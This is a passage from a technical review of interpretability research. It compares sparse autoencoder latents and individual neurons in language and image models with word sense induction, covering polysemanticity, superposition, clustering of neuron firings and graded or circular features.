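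The two tests also measure different things. PS-Eval uses only the most active latent, while Ait Hou and Hwa count all the latents that fire regularly. If the most active latent on a word is usually one of its few sense-blind ones, it will rarely change with the word's sense, even though most of the active latents aren't sense-blind.

### Topics and parts of speech

The most favourable results for autoencoders come from *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026), which compares the components of a model's activation vectors with autoencoder latents on five datasets. These are labelled for part of speech, type of named entity, news topic, emotion and category of encyclopedia article. None of the datasets tests different senses of the same word.

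They measured how differently a unit's activations are distributed across the labelled concepts. If fᵢ is the distribution for concept i, M is the average of all k distributions and H is entropy, the unit's separability score is

D = √[(H(M) − (1/k) Σᵢ H(fᵢ)) / log₂ k]

The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For example, suppose a unit has only two activation levels, high and low. If it is high on 70% of the examples of one concept and 30% of the examples of another, its score is 0.34. With 84% and 16%, the score is 0.60.

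In Gemma 2 2B, the average score for parts of speech was 0.34 for the model's own units, 0.54 for an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents and 0.60 for one with about 65,000. For news topics, the scores were 0.37, 0.65 and 0.71. Autoencoders also scored higher on the other three datasets and in an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

A unit with a high score isn't necessarily monosemantic in the usual sense. A latent that always fired at strength 3 for the riverside sense of *bank* and at strength 8 for the financial sense would score 1, although it responds to both. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this because they think a unit with clearly separate activation ranges may still count as monosemantic.

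The score also gives sparse units an advantage. A unit that fires for only one concept scores 1, so a latent that fires once in the whole dataset gets a perfect score. Larger and sparser dictionaries had higher scores, but they also have more latents that fire rarely. A comparison with random latents that fire equally often would show how much of the improvement is real, much as comparisons with random clusters did for word sense induction.

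The advantage of autoencoders is probably not just an artefact of the score. Fereidouni and colleagues also tried to make each model fail at recognising one concept while leaving the others intact. Their method reduces an activation in proportion to the probability that it came from the target concept. On news topics, applying it to the model's own units lowered accuracy on the target topic by 35 points more than on the other topics. With the larger autoencoder, the difference was 60 points. Across both autoencoder sizes and several sparsity settings, autoencoders gave better results in 38 of 40 comparisons. With the relevant units switched off completely instead, autoencoders did better in only 19 of 40.

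The Gemma autoencoder that scored 52% on PS-Eval belongs to the same public collection, Gemma Scope, as the ones that did well here, so the difference in results probably comes mainly from the tasks. News articles about sport and business differ in many of their words, so latents for topics are enough to distinguish them. These latents should also help separate the two senses of *bank* when they occur in different kinds of text, but not senses that occur in the same kind.

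### Is a word form a feature?

A latent that fires on every sense of *bank* responds to a single property of the input, the presence of that word. Whether this is a failure depends on what we want latents to represent.

Ait Hou and Hwa treat sense-blind latents as a problem because people usually interpret latents as concepts. Someone who suppresses a latent they believe represents lending may also change what the model writes about rivers. Ait Hou and Hwa found a similar effect when editing facts that involve one sense of a word. When they protected the sense-blind neurons, a score for how selectively the edit affected that sense rose from 0.519 to 0.540, a statistically significant but small improvement. They suggest adding a penalty for word identity when training autoencoders.

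But a language model has to represent the word itself as well as its meaning, because it has to copy names exactly, spell and rhyme words, and complete fixed phrases. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that some attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, copy exact tokens while others copy meanings. With the token-copying heads switched off, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated word for word.

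In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) used the weights of these heads to extract each kind of information from Llama 2 7B's activations. In the part that carries meaning, subtracting *Greece* from *Athens* and adding *China* gave a vector close to *Beijing*. Such arithmetic gave the right nearest word 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the unaltered activations. In the part that carries written form, *coding* minus *code* plus *dance* gave *dancing*. These results show that the model uses information about written form partly separately from meaning, but not that it has a separate direction for every word.

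Ait Hou and Hwa themselves point out that a neuron detecting the form *bank* responds to only one thing, which also supports treating a word form as a feature. By the same reasoning, an autoencoder latent dedicated to that form is monosemantic. The autoencoder fails to separate the senses of *bank* only if no other active latents distinguish them.

Suppose an autoencoder represents *bank* with these latents:

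| | Word form *bank* | Finance | Rivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Riverside | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The finance and river latents separate the senses perfectly. But the same latent is most active in both cases, so PS-Eval would count the pair as a mistake. By Ait Hou and Hwa's method, one of the three latents would be sense-blind, and this 33% share is within the range they report for real autoencoders.

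Another autoencoder could have one latent for *bank* in financial text and another for *bank* in text about rivers. It would score perfectly on both tests and need only one active latent at a time. But no latent would represent what the two occurrences have in common, and a researcher looking for the word *bank* would have to find both latents. Like the "blue square" latent, each of these latents combines two features that the model may represent separately, so a dictionary could improve its score on both tests by merging features it should keep separate.

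## Can a neuron's firings be sorted into senses?

Some researchers study a neuron without training an autoencoder. They collect the inputs on which it fires strongly and cluster them, much as a word sense induction program clusters the occurrences of a word. Their methods differ mainly in whether they compare firings by the activity of the surrounding neurons, by the causes of the firing, or by written descriptions of the text.

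### Clustering by the layer's activations

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, studied a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. For each hidden neuron, they took the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that activated it most. They represented each image by the activations of the neurons in the same layer, compressed these vectors to two dimensions and ran k-means. They then made a synthetic picture of each cluster, or facet, by averaging the 15 images nearest the cluster's centre and adjusting the result until it activated the neuron strongly.

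They also applied the method to output neurons, which give the class of an image. The facets of the "grocery store" neuron included rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and a shop front seen from the car park. The network was trained to give all these pictures the same label, so the facets resemble the related senses of a polysemous word more than the unrelated meanings of a homonym.

Nguyen and colleagues set the number of facets, k, to ten and noted that a different k would give more or fewer. Getting ten facets is therefore not evidence that a neuron responds to ten kinds of picture, just as Schütze's fixed number of clusters didn't show how many senses a word had.

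In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) also clustered the activations produced by the images that most strongly activate a neuron. They used the clusters to find directions, each combining several neurons, that separate the features mixed in the single neuron.

A layer's activations represent everything in an image, including things that have nothing to do with why the neuron fired. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that fires for vegetation on the horizon. A clustering program can treat two pictures that make this neuron fire as very different because one also contains an aeroplane and the other a boat.

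### Clustering by causes

Dreyer and colleagues instead compare what made the neuron fire. For each image, they estimate how much each neuron i in the layer below contributed to the activation of the neuron k that they are studying:

Rᵢ = aᵢ × ∂aₖ/∂aᵢ

A lower neuron's contribution to neuron k is the lower neuron's activation multiplied by the rate at which a small change in that activation would change neuron k's activation. The program clusters the lists of contributions.

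Suppose a neuron adds the outputs of a citation detector and a Korean detector, but not the output of a third unit that detects legal topics.

| Firing | Activations (citation, Korean, law) | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Citation in a law article | (4, 0, 6) | (4, 0, 0) |
| Citation in a physics article | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) |
| Korean court ruling | (0, 4, 6) | (0, 4, 0) |

Measured by activations, the law article is 6 away from the physics article but only 5.7 away from the Korean ruling, so a program that sorts the texts into two clusters would put the two legal texts together. Measured by contributions, the law and physics citations are identical, and the Korean text is the one that differs. Schütze's context vectors have a similar weakness, because they include every common word near *bank*, even those unrelated to its meaning.

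Dreyer and colleagues tested the method on the next-to-last layer of three image classifiers, using the 100 images that activated each neuron most. It separated the lipstick images from the wild boar images for the neuron mentioned earlier. It also divided another neuron's images into white spots on dark round objects and white spots on birds' wings, which are much more alike than lipsticks and wild boars.

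To check the clusters, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part relevant to the neuron and measured the similarity of the crops with CLIP, a separate image model. Clustering by contributions gave more distinct groups than clustering by activations, both with two clusters, their main setting, and with three, four or five. They used CLIP in place of human judgement and acknowledge that tests with people are still needed.

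With k fixed at two, the program splits even neurons that respond to one thing, such as lines or coral. Dreyer and colleagues therefore measured how polysemantic a neuron is by subtracting the average distance within clusters from the average distance between them. McCarthy and colleagues' clusterability measures serve the same purpose for words.

### Clustering written descriptions

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) clusters descriptions of a language model's neurons instead of the firings themselves. GPT-4o reads excerpts on which a neuron fires strongly and writes explanations of what makes the neuron fire. It then splits the explanations into sentences that each state a single condition, such as the presence of the symbol #. Another model turns the sentences into vectors, and the HDBSCAN algorithm clusters them.

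HDBSCAN looks for dense groups of points, so the user doesn't have to set the number of clusters, only the minimum cluster size. Liu and colleagues set that minimum at two sentences. GPT-4o then revises one description from each cluster to better predict the neuron's activations. This revision doesn't change the number of modes.

"What Word Sense Induction Reveals about Polysemantic Neurons and Superposition" examines the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B had an average of 4.5 to 5.5 modes, depending on the layer, while those in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B had 2.2 to 2.5. Neurons that fire this often may have more uses than most other neurons.

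A lexicographer would merge many of these modes. One Llama neuron has a mode for the token *Rolla*, another for towns known for an institution or event, and another for towns of any kind. Every mention of the town of Rolla fits both the first mode and the last. An earlier method gave this neuron a single description, that it fires on the names of certain American towns, often in connection with a university. Another neuron has six modes, all about computer code, and three involve the symbol # or the start of a comment.

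The method therefore counts different descriptions of the same use as well as different uses. It may also miss a rare use, because HDBSCAN can leave a sentence out of every cluster if no other sentence is close to it.

### Clustering by causes and effects

Many recent language models use gated neurons, which have two sets of input weights, g and u. If x is the vector that enters the layer, the neuron's activation is

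a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU is a smoothed version of the ReLU, so the activation a is usually small unless g · x is positive. When g · x is positive, the gate is open, and the sign of u · x determines the sign of a. The neuron multiplies a fixed output vector w by a and adds the result to the residual stream. It can therefore fire strongly in two directions, called its poles, adding or subtracting a multiple of w.

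In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied neurons of this kind in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model. For each firing, they traced a subcircuit of the earlier neurons that drive the activation and the later neurons that use the output. They then clustered the subcircuits into modes. Two firings belong to the same mode if they play the same part in the computation, even if the texts seem unrelated. Dreyer and colleagues had looked only at the causes of a firing, and only one layer down.

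Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have a single mode or one mode that accounts for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect. The rest have a few modes, and some neurons are truly polysemantic. One neuron for Colorado has a rare mode for tornadoes. Describing it as a Colorado neuron would nearly always be right but would miss the tornadoes, much as giving every word one sense scores well but misses every rare sense.

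They also tested how much the weak firings matter. The model is a mixture of experts, in which each MLP layer contains many small networks (the experts) and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. This supports concentrating on strong firings, but the loss is an average over a large amount of text, so a small rise could hide a large effect on a few unusual passages.

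### One mode, two or four

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles do mainly one thing, though many of these also have minor related uses. Roughly 7% have two related jobs, and Cammarata doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Cammarata, who also works at Goodfire, calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

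These figures are much better than earlier ones. In Bricken and colleagues' 2023 study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started, also in 2023, could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the improvement to better tools and newer models.

Part of the difference may also come from what researchers count. If a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole (0.9 × 0.9). Even those neurons could have unrelated jobs at the two poles, which would make them polysemantic by the usual definition.

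Cammarata says that the figure also depends on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". For example, a neuron that fires strongly for the *Titanic* fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines and other technology of the time. Some of its seemingly unrelated firings come just before the word *boat*.

Suppose such a neuron fires 100 times in a sample of text. The numbers here are invented.

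| Use | Firings | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| The sinking of the *Titanic* | 20 | 9 |
| "Missed the", just before *boat* | 5 | 6 |
| Other sea voyages | 25 | 4 |
| Steam engines | 50 | 2 |

We also need a measure of how related these uses are, from 0 to 1. Let the *Titanic* score 0.7 with other voyages and 0.5 with steam engines, and let voyages and steam engines score 0.4 with each other. "Missed the boat" scores 0.3 with voyages, 0.2 with the *Titanic* and 0.1 with steam engines. We link two uses if their score reaches a cut-off, and count any uses joined by a chain of links as one mode. The number of modes is then:

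| Firings included | Cut-off 0.8 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of at least 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Activation of at least 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Activation of at least 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 4 | 2 | 1 |

With a strict standard of relatedness, including weaker firings raises the number of senses from one to four. With the loosest standard, the number rises from one to two, then returns to one because the voyages connect the *Titanic* to "missed the boat". In McCarthy and colleagues' data, one use of *post* connected two other uses in the same way.

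The neuron's main sense also depends on whether we count firings or add up their activations. Steam engines account for half of the firings but only 24% of the total activation, while the *Titanic* accounts for 44% (180 out of 410). A researcher who reads only the strongest examples would see only the *Titanic*. Lexicographers can leave out a rare sense, but they don't have this difficulty, because occurrences of a word like *bank* don't vary in strength and each counts once.

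A method that compares the neuron's effects might give yet another count. If it makes *boat* more likely both in reports of the *Titanic* and after "missed the", Tigges and colleagues' approach could put those firings in one mode, although a reader would see no connection between the texts.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata thinks the number of jobs a neuron has matters less than why they share that neuron. The proposed reason is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's response spreads during training from one thing to something related, and from there to something else. One neuron at first detected the letters *iy*, later detected *diy* as well, and then *do it yourself*, which doesn't contain *iy*.

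This closely resembles sense extension in words, such as the chains of uses that grew from *handbag*. But a word usually keeps its form while its meaning changes, whereas in Cammarata's example, spelling links *iy* to *diy* and meaning links *diy* to *do it yourself*.

Dictionaries list the more common results of sense extension as separate senses. By the same standard, a neuron whose uses grew by recursive generalization can still be polysemantic. Knowing one of its uses should help a researcher guess the rest, which is much harder when superposition is the cause, since features can then share a neuron just because they rarely occur together.

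The best test is to follow a neuron through training, as Cammarata has done, and see whether the intermediate uses appear in the right order. Looking for connections in a neuron only after training is less convincing, since people can find a chain of associations between almost any two things. Researchers could correct for this by asking the same judges to connect uses drawn at random from different neurons, as Pedersen used random clusters to test scores for induced senses.

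Cammarata's most detailed evidence comes from image models. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit that became the original example of superposition. It appeared to spread a car feature over several unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now thinks they misinterpreted the circuit, because no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons.

The circuit came from InceptionV1, a network whose last layer had almost no neurons that were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained a version with changes to the architecture that help deep layers learn, and 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Both networks had the same number of neurons and the same training data. If a shortage of neurons had forced the original network to mix its features, the new one should have had to mix them too.

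Cammarata also trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while in the larger ones different neurons detected different cars. A shortage of neurons therefore led to coarser categories rather than combinations of unrelated things. This is strong evidence against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1's neurons. The same conclusion is less certain for language models, where Cammarata relies on early audits and, for the closer checks, small samples.

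### What one firing adds

A neuron that fires on unrelated texts may still have the same effect in all of them. Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore studied both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*).

Researchers found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the token *John* in two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatically generated description of the texts on which the neuron fires doesn't mention *John*.

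Clustering the texts would probably produce two groups, one about computer security and one about the Bible, but clustering the tokens the neuron promotes would produce only one. The security program and the evangelist share only a name, so the neuron's output is a word form with two meanings. Whether the neuron has one function depends on whether a word form counts as a feature.

Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' outputs with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates a model's activations into words. It does this by estimating how small changes in a layer affect the model's later computation, averaged over many positions in a text. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

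This figure describes single firings, not the range of a neuron's uses. Similarly, hardly any occurrence of *bank* means both a lender and a riverside, but the word still has both senses. A neuron always adds a positive or negative multiple of the same vector w, but it can do so in unrelated contexts, and later layers can use the result differently in each.

Still, the result supports assigning each firing to one mode. If real neurons, like the coordinates in the three-feature example, seldom mix two features in a single firing, hard clustering loses little.

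The estimate depends on how well the lens works. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in the text add a lot of noise to the average, and they have built an improved lens that mostly discards those positions. If the older lens missed a concept, a neuron's output would look simpler than it is.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice, choosing them by both what makes them fire and what they add. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' responses are therefore meaningful enough to use without further training, even if they don't match the categories exactly.

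### Is there superposition in the neurons?

Many researchers still assume that neurons are polysemantic. In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson wrote in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that each neuron's activation contributes to several features and that its contribution depends on the context. This is an assumption rather than a finding of their study, which is about the weights that connect a model's components.

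*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that superposition, or something like it, occurs in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. The claim is about well-trained models that use nearly all of their capacity, since a model with spare capacity does not have to compress anything.

Linsefors gives four reasons. Superposition throughout the model would cause too much interference. The residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. Correcting the errors that superposition causes in the neurons would probably take more resources than superposition saved. And a Goodfire method that divides a model's weights into components produced fewer active MLP components than there are MLP neurons, so the MLPs don't seem to perform more functions than they have neurons.

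GPT-2 small illustrates the second reason. Its residual stream has 768 dimensions, and 36,864 MLP neurons in 12 layers write to it. At most 768 of their output vectors can be at right angles to one another, so many must overlap even if every neuron does only one thing. Linsefors's view is therefore compatible with Cammarata's account of neurons and with the use of autoencoders on the residual stream.

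Only the last reason is based on a direct measurement, and it depends on whether the method finds all the components. Even if Linsefors is right, neurons may still be polysemantic, because rotated features, random starting weights and the training loss can all give a neuron unrelated uses without superposition. Recursive generalization can too, if the chain is long enough.

### How many neurons does a prediction need?

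Aryaman Arora and colleagues instead counted how many neurons a particular task requires. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the beginnings of sentences, such as "The athlete that the managers", and measured how much higher it scored the correct verb, *like*, than *likes*. They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this difference, kept the highest-ranked ones, and replaced all the other activations with averages. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve the difference almost completely.

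Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse than autoencoder latents. According to Arora and colleagues, this was partly because researchers had measured the output of the MLP layer, after its second matrix, instead of the neurons' own activations. The coordinates of that output, like those of the residual stream, have no special status. Using the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

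The experiment shows that few neurons matter for verb agreement, but it doesn't show that each of them has only one mode. A neuron that helps choose between *like* and *likes* could do something unrelated in another text.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, measures how many neurons a model needs to preserve its predictions in general. The test keeps the strongest activations on each token, sets the rest to zero, and allows the loss to rise by 2.9%, the increase Tigges and colleagues reported. It covers 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters.

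Larger models needed more neurons, but these made up a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Tigges and colleagues used a model with a shared expert that processes every token, but they left that expert out of the test. When its neurons are counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

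These numbers suggest that explaining a whole prediction would take a lot of work even if every neuron were easy to understand. The 200 neurons Arora and colleagues found account for a single choice between two forms of a verb. But the numbers don't measure how many modes a neuron has. A larger model may need more neurons because it makes more distinctions, even if each neuron still has only one function.

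The reply also questions how selective the neurons are. In two mixture-of-experts models, the strongest activations of an expert's neurons fell on few different tokens, but only among the tokens that the router sent to that expert. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from grouping the tokens first.

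In the same way, *bank* seems to have only one sense if we read only financial news. The neurons really are restricted, because the router is part of the model and never sends them the other tokens. But this means results from a mixture of experts may not apply to models without a router. The reply's comparison also left out the Goodfire model, whose router depends much less on which token it receives. In a later study, inneratom-ai will label neurons to test the 90% estimate.

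The choice of texts matters too. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which prompts and documents the Goodfire results came from, and suggests testing nonsense, malicious prompts and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. People want to interpret models partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, which may be rare in a sample of ordinary text.

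Tigges and colleagues' own results give some support to this concern. A language model, given descriptions of the neurons, wrote passages that activated them more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of text. So even a very large sample doesn't contain the inputs that activate a neuron most. Induced word senses similarly depend on the sample. Yao and Van Durme's program found more senses per word in the British National Corpus than in the less varied *Wall Street Journal*.

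## Are meanings separate units at all?

Clustering a word's occurrences into senses, or a neuron's activations into modes, produces groups whether or not the data fall into groups. Sparse coding similarly assumes separate units, because each item in its dictionary has one fixed direction. Researchers have found cases in both words and neurons where one meaning seems to blend gradually into another.

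### Rating every sense

Annotators usually have to choose the one dictionary sense that best fits a word in a sentence. Erk, McCarthy and Gaylord (2013), in *Measuring Word Meaning in Context*, instead asked untrained annotators to rate how well each of the word's WordNet senses applies, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). Three people rated 430 sentences in the first round, and eight rated 260 in the second.

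Three annotators rated senses of the word "paper" in a sentence that mentions "a separate paper which is being prepared". All three gave a 5 to "scholarly article". They gave 3, 3 and 5 to "essay", and 5, 3 and 1 to "medium for written communication".

Annotators gave the top rating to more than one sense for 46% of sentences in the first round and 30% in the second. In SemCor, whose annotators normally picked a single sense, only 0.3% of sentences have more than one. But the task affects these figures. Half of the second-round annotators had already labelled the same sentences with a single best sense, and they gave the top rating to more than one sense for 23% of sentences. The other half did so for 36%.

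Two top ratings show that the listed senses overlap, but not that a sense can fit partly. The middle ratings of 2, 3 and 4 are better evidence of partial fit. They made up 39% of the total in the first round and 20% in the second, and every annotator used them. Erk and colleagues also found that no fixed way of merging the senses could account for all the ratings.

They also asked people to compare two uses of a word without seeing any dictionary senses. Between 39% and 52% of these ratings were in the middle of the scale. But people often disagreed. For example, in one pair of sentences for "dismiss", the first was about dismissing our actions as irrelevant and the second was about dismissing a "Gremlin", an inner voice. The pair's eight ratings ranged from 1 to 5 and averaged about 3.

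If uses are points in a space, the distance between two of them can't be greater than a detour through a third. Erk and colleagues defined distance as 6 minus the average similarity rating, and found that 99.2% of triples in the first round and all in the second met this condition. The test is lenient, because even two identical uses have a distance of 1. Completely separate senses would also pass it, with ratings of 5 within a sense and 1 between senses. The result supports treating uses as points in a space but doesn't show whether the space has gaps.

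### A competition for graded senses

*SemEval-2013 Task 13* (Jurgens and Klapaftis, 2013) tested whether induction programs could assign several senses to one occurrence of a word and weight them by how well they applied. The data had 4,664 occurrences of 50 words. Workers on a crowdsourcing site labelled them first, but often wrongly, so Jurgens and Klapaftis labelled the occurrences themselves.

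The annotators gave each occurrence an average of 1.12 senses, so at most 12% of occurrences could have had more than one. This is far below the 46% in Erk and colleagues' first round, even though it counts senses that applied only partly. Jurgens and Klapaftis attribute the difference to trained annotators. Training may remove mistakes, but it may also teach people to look for a single answer, as the single-sense task seems to have done. Even the trained annotators often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.50 overall, 0.90 for the noun *number* and 0 for the verb *win*.

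An occurrence of a word can have two senses for different reasons. Jurgens and Klapaftis give an example where a writer uses *dark* to suggest both a lack of light and secrecy. In another, "I ask because" could mean asking a person or asking a question, and more context would settle which. Neither example requires a meaning halfway between the two senses. *What Do Graded Decisions Tell Us about Verb Uses* lists further causes of overlap, including regular polysemy and dictionary entries that list compatible uses as separate senses.

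The induction programs gave occurrences far too many senses, averaging between 5.3 and 6.8 each after their answers were converted to WordNet senses. When the organisers kept only the strongest sense in each answer, the programs did much better on the single-sense occurrences. The best scored 64%, compared with 48% for always choosing the most frequent sense in SemCor.

Jurgens and Klapaftis also adapted B-cubed and mutual information to partial membership of clusters, but the familiar useless answers still scored highest. Putting every occurrence in one cluster scored 0.62 on the new B-cubed, compared with 0.48 for the best program. Giving each occurrence its own cluster scored 0.071 on the new mutual information, compared with 0.065 for the best program.

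### Evidence from reaction times

Ratings record what people say about meanings when asked, but psychologists can also measure how quickly people understand a word after seeing it used in another sense. *Word Meaning Is Both Categorical and Continuous* (Trott and Bergen, 2023) uses this method to compare two theories. In the first, the mind stores separate senses, like a dictionary. In the second, a word's uses occupy a continuous space, and senses are only convenient names for regions of it.

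Earlier experiments don't settle whether meanings are separate units. When people have to decide whether a string of letters is a word, they recognise homonyms more slowly than words with related senses. People who had seen "wrapping paper" were also worse at recognising *paper* in "liberal paper" than in "shredded paper", even though the newspaper and material meanings are related. Separate entries would explain these results, but so would a continuous space in which unrelated meanings lie further apart than related ones.

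Trott and Bergen therefore measured distance and sense boundaries separately. Their 180 participants read pairs of sentences, such as "They liked the marinated lamb" and "They liked the friendly lamb", and judged whether each sentence made sense. The researchers used two dictionaries to determine whether the shared word had changed sense, and the distance between its BERT vectors to measure how much its context had changed.

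Participants judged the second sentence correctly 89.3% of the time when the word kept its sense and 79.9% of the time when it didn't. Their correct answers were also about 90 milliseconds faster when the sense stayed the same. The sense boundary helped predict accuracy and speed even after accounting for distance, which counts against a purely continuous theory. But distance also helped predict speed after accounting for the boundary, so the results count against a purely dictionary-like theory too. Trott and Bergen conclude that people have a continuous space of meanings, and that they also have sense categories that affect how they use that space.

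The evidence for categories depends on how well BERT measures distance. BERT learned only from text, so it may miss differences between a live lamb and a cooked one that matter to people. The dictionaries' boundaries might capture those differences and so improve the predictions even if the mind had no separate senses. This objection is weaker against the evidence for a graded effect, because a poor measure of distance would make that effect harder to find.

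### The circle of weekdays

Most work on sparse autoencoders assumes that a feature is one-dimensional, meaning that it has a single direction and varies only in strength. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) looks for features that need at least two dimensions.

Any two features together fill two dimensions, so Engels and colleagues needed a way to exclude mere pairs. They call a two-dimensional feature reducible if rotating and shifting the axes can split it into two independent features, or into two that are never active together. A place's latitude and longitude might be an example of the first kind, and breeds of dog of the second. A feature that can't be split either way is irreducible. Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues turned them into scores.

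"Not All Language Model Features Are Linear" grouped the latents of a GPT-2 autoencoder by the similarity of their directions and examined what each of the 1,000 groups reconstructed. In three of the groups, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th of the 1,000 for irreducibility.

The calendar order of the weekdays around the circle suggests that they form one feature. Seven items can go around a circle in 360 different orders, ignoring rotations and reflections, so calendar order would be unlikely by chance. The circle alone doesn't prove that the weekdays form one feature, because superposition could also arrange seven unrelated features in a circle, like the three vectors at 120 degrees in the earlier example.

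Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circle, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 answered 8, about what guessing would get, so a model can have the circle without being able to use it for this task. In the other two models, the researchers moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with average values. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation vector with the one for the other day.

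A feature can have two dimensions and still be discrete. In ordinary text, a model's representations of the weekdays sit at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. Olah (2024), in *What is a Linear Representation? What is a Multidimensional Feature?*, suggests checking whether "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues ran a similar test on Mistral 7B and found that "very early" moved a day's representation towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next. The model can therefore represent times between the named days. The heptagon may have gaps only because English has names for the days but few for the times between them.

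Researchers don't yet know how common such features are. Engels and colleagues found few that they could interpret, and they can't say whether others are rare, have more than two dimensions or were missed by their method.

### Covering a circle with latents

Feature manifolds are features that lie along a curve or surface, such as a circle. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders with 4, 8 or 24 latents on points from a circle. Each latent fired on its own arc, and the arcs became shorter as the number of latents grew, so counting latents does not give the number of features in a circle.

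We can compare a continuous circle with seven separate points spaced evenly around it. Suppose that only one latent can be active at a time, though its strength can vary, and that the latents point in the best possible directions. The average squared error for a circle of radius 1 is then:

| Latents | Continuous circle | Seven points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.064 | 0 |
| 14 | 0.017 | 0 |
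| 24 | 0.006 | 0 |

With four latents, the two cases look much the same. With more latents, the error for the seven points reaches zero at the correct number, while the error for the circle keeps falling. Likewise, k-means would divide the circle into as many arcs as the user asked for, each with a centre that someone could mistake for a sense.

Grouping by chains of links, as in the *post* example, doesn't settle the number either. Suppose we link two latents when the cosine between their directions is at least 0.9. With 24 latents spaced evenly around the circle, neighbours have a cosine of 0.97, so all of them form one group. With eight evenly spaced latents, neighbours have a cosine of 0.71, so none are linked and there are eight groups.

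An ordinary autoencoder can have two latents active at once, so it can reconstruct the circle exactly with four latents, one for each direction along the two axes. Their activations add up to 1.27 on average, while a single latent pointing straight at the input would have an activation of 1. Under an L1 penalty with weight λ, covering the circle with many narrow latents can therefore lower the loss by up to 0.27λ. This resembles feature splitting, except that there is no final set of narrow features.

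Michaud and colleagues worried that common manifolds might use up latents that could have represented rarer features. In their model, the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of features that a dictionary of N latents finds grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many features. In one simulation with a single very common manifold, 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

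Real autoencoders may avoid this problem. When the points varied in both direction and distance from the centre, the artificial autoencoders gained almost nothing from using more than about two latents per dimension, or four for a circle. A likely reason is that a latent with a fixed threshold fires on a wider arc for points farther from the centre, so narrow arcs no longer fit together. Points on the weekday circle also vary in distance from the centre. In an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, Michaud and colleagues found few latents with nearly identical directions, though they would expect to find many if many latents covered the same manifold. They leave open whether the problem occurs in practice.

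### Latents that fire together

If a group of latents covers one continuous feature, examining them separately can be misleading. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for latents in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B that fire on the same token more often than they would by chance.

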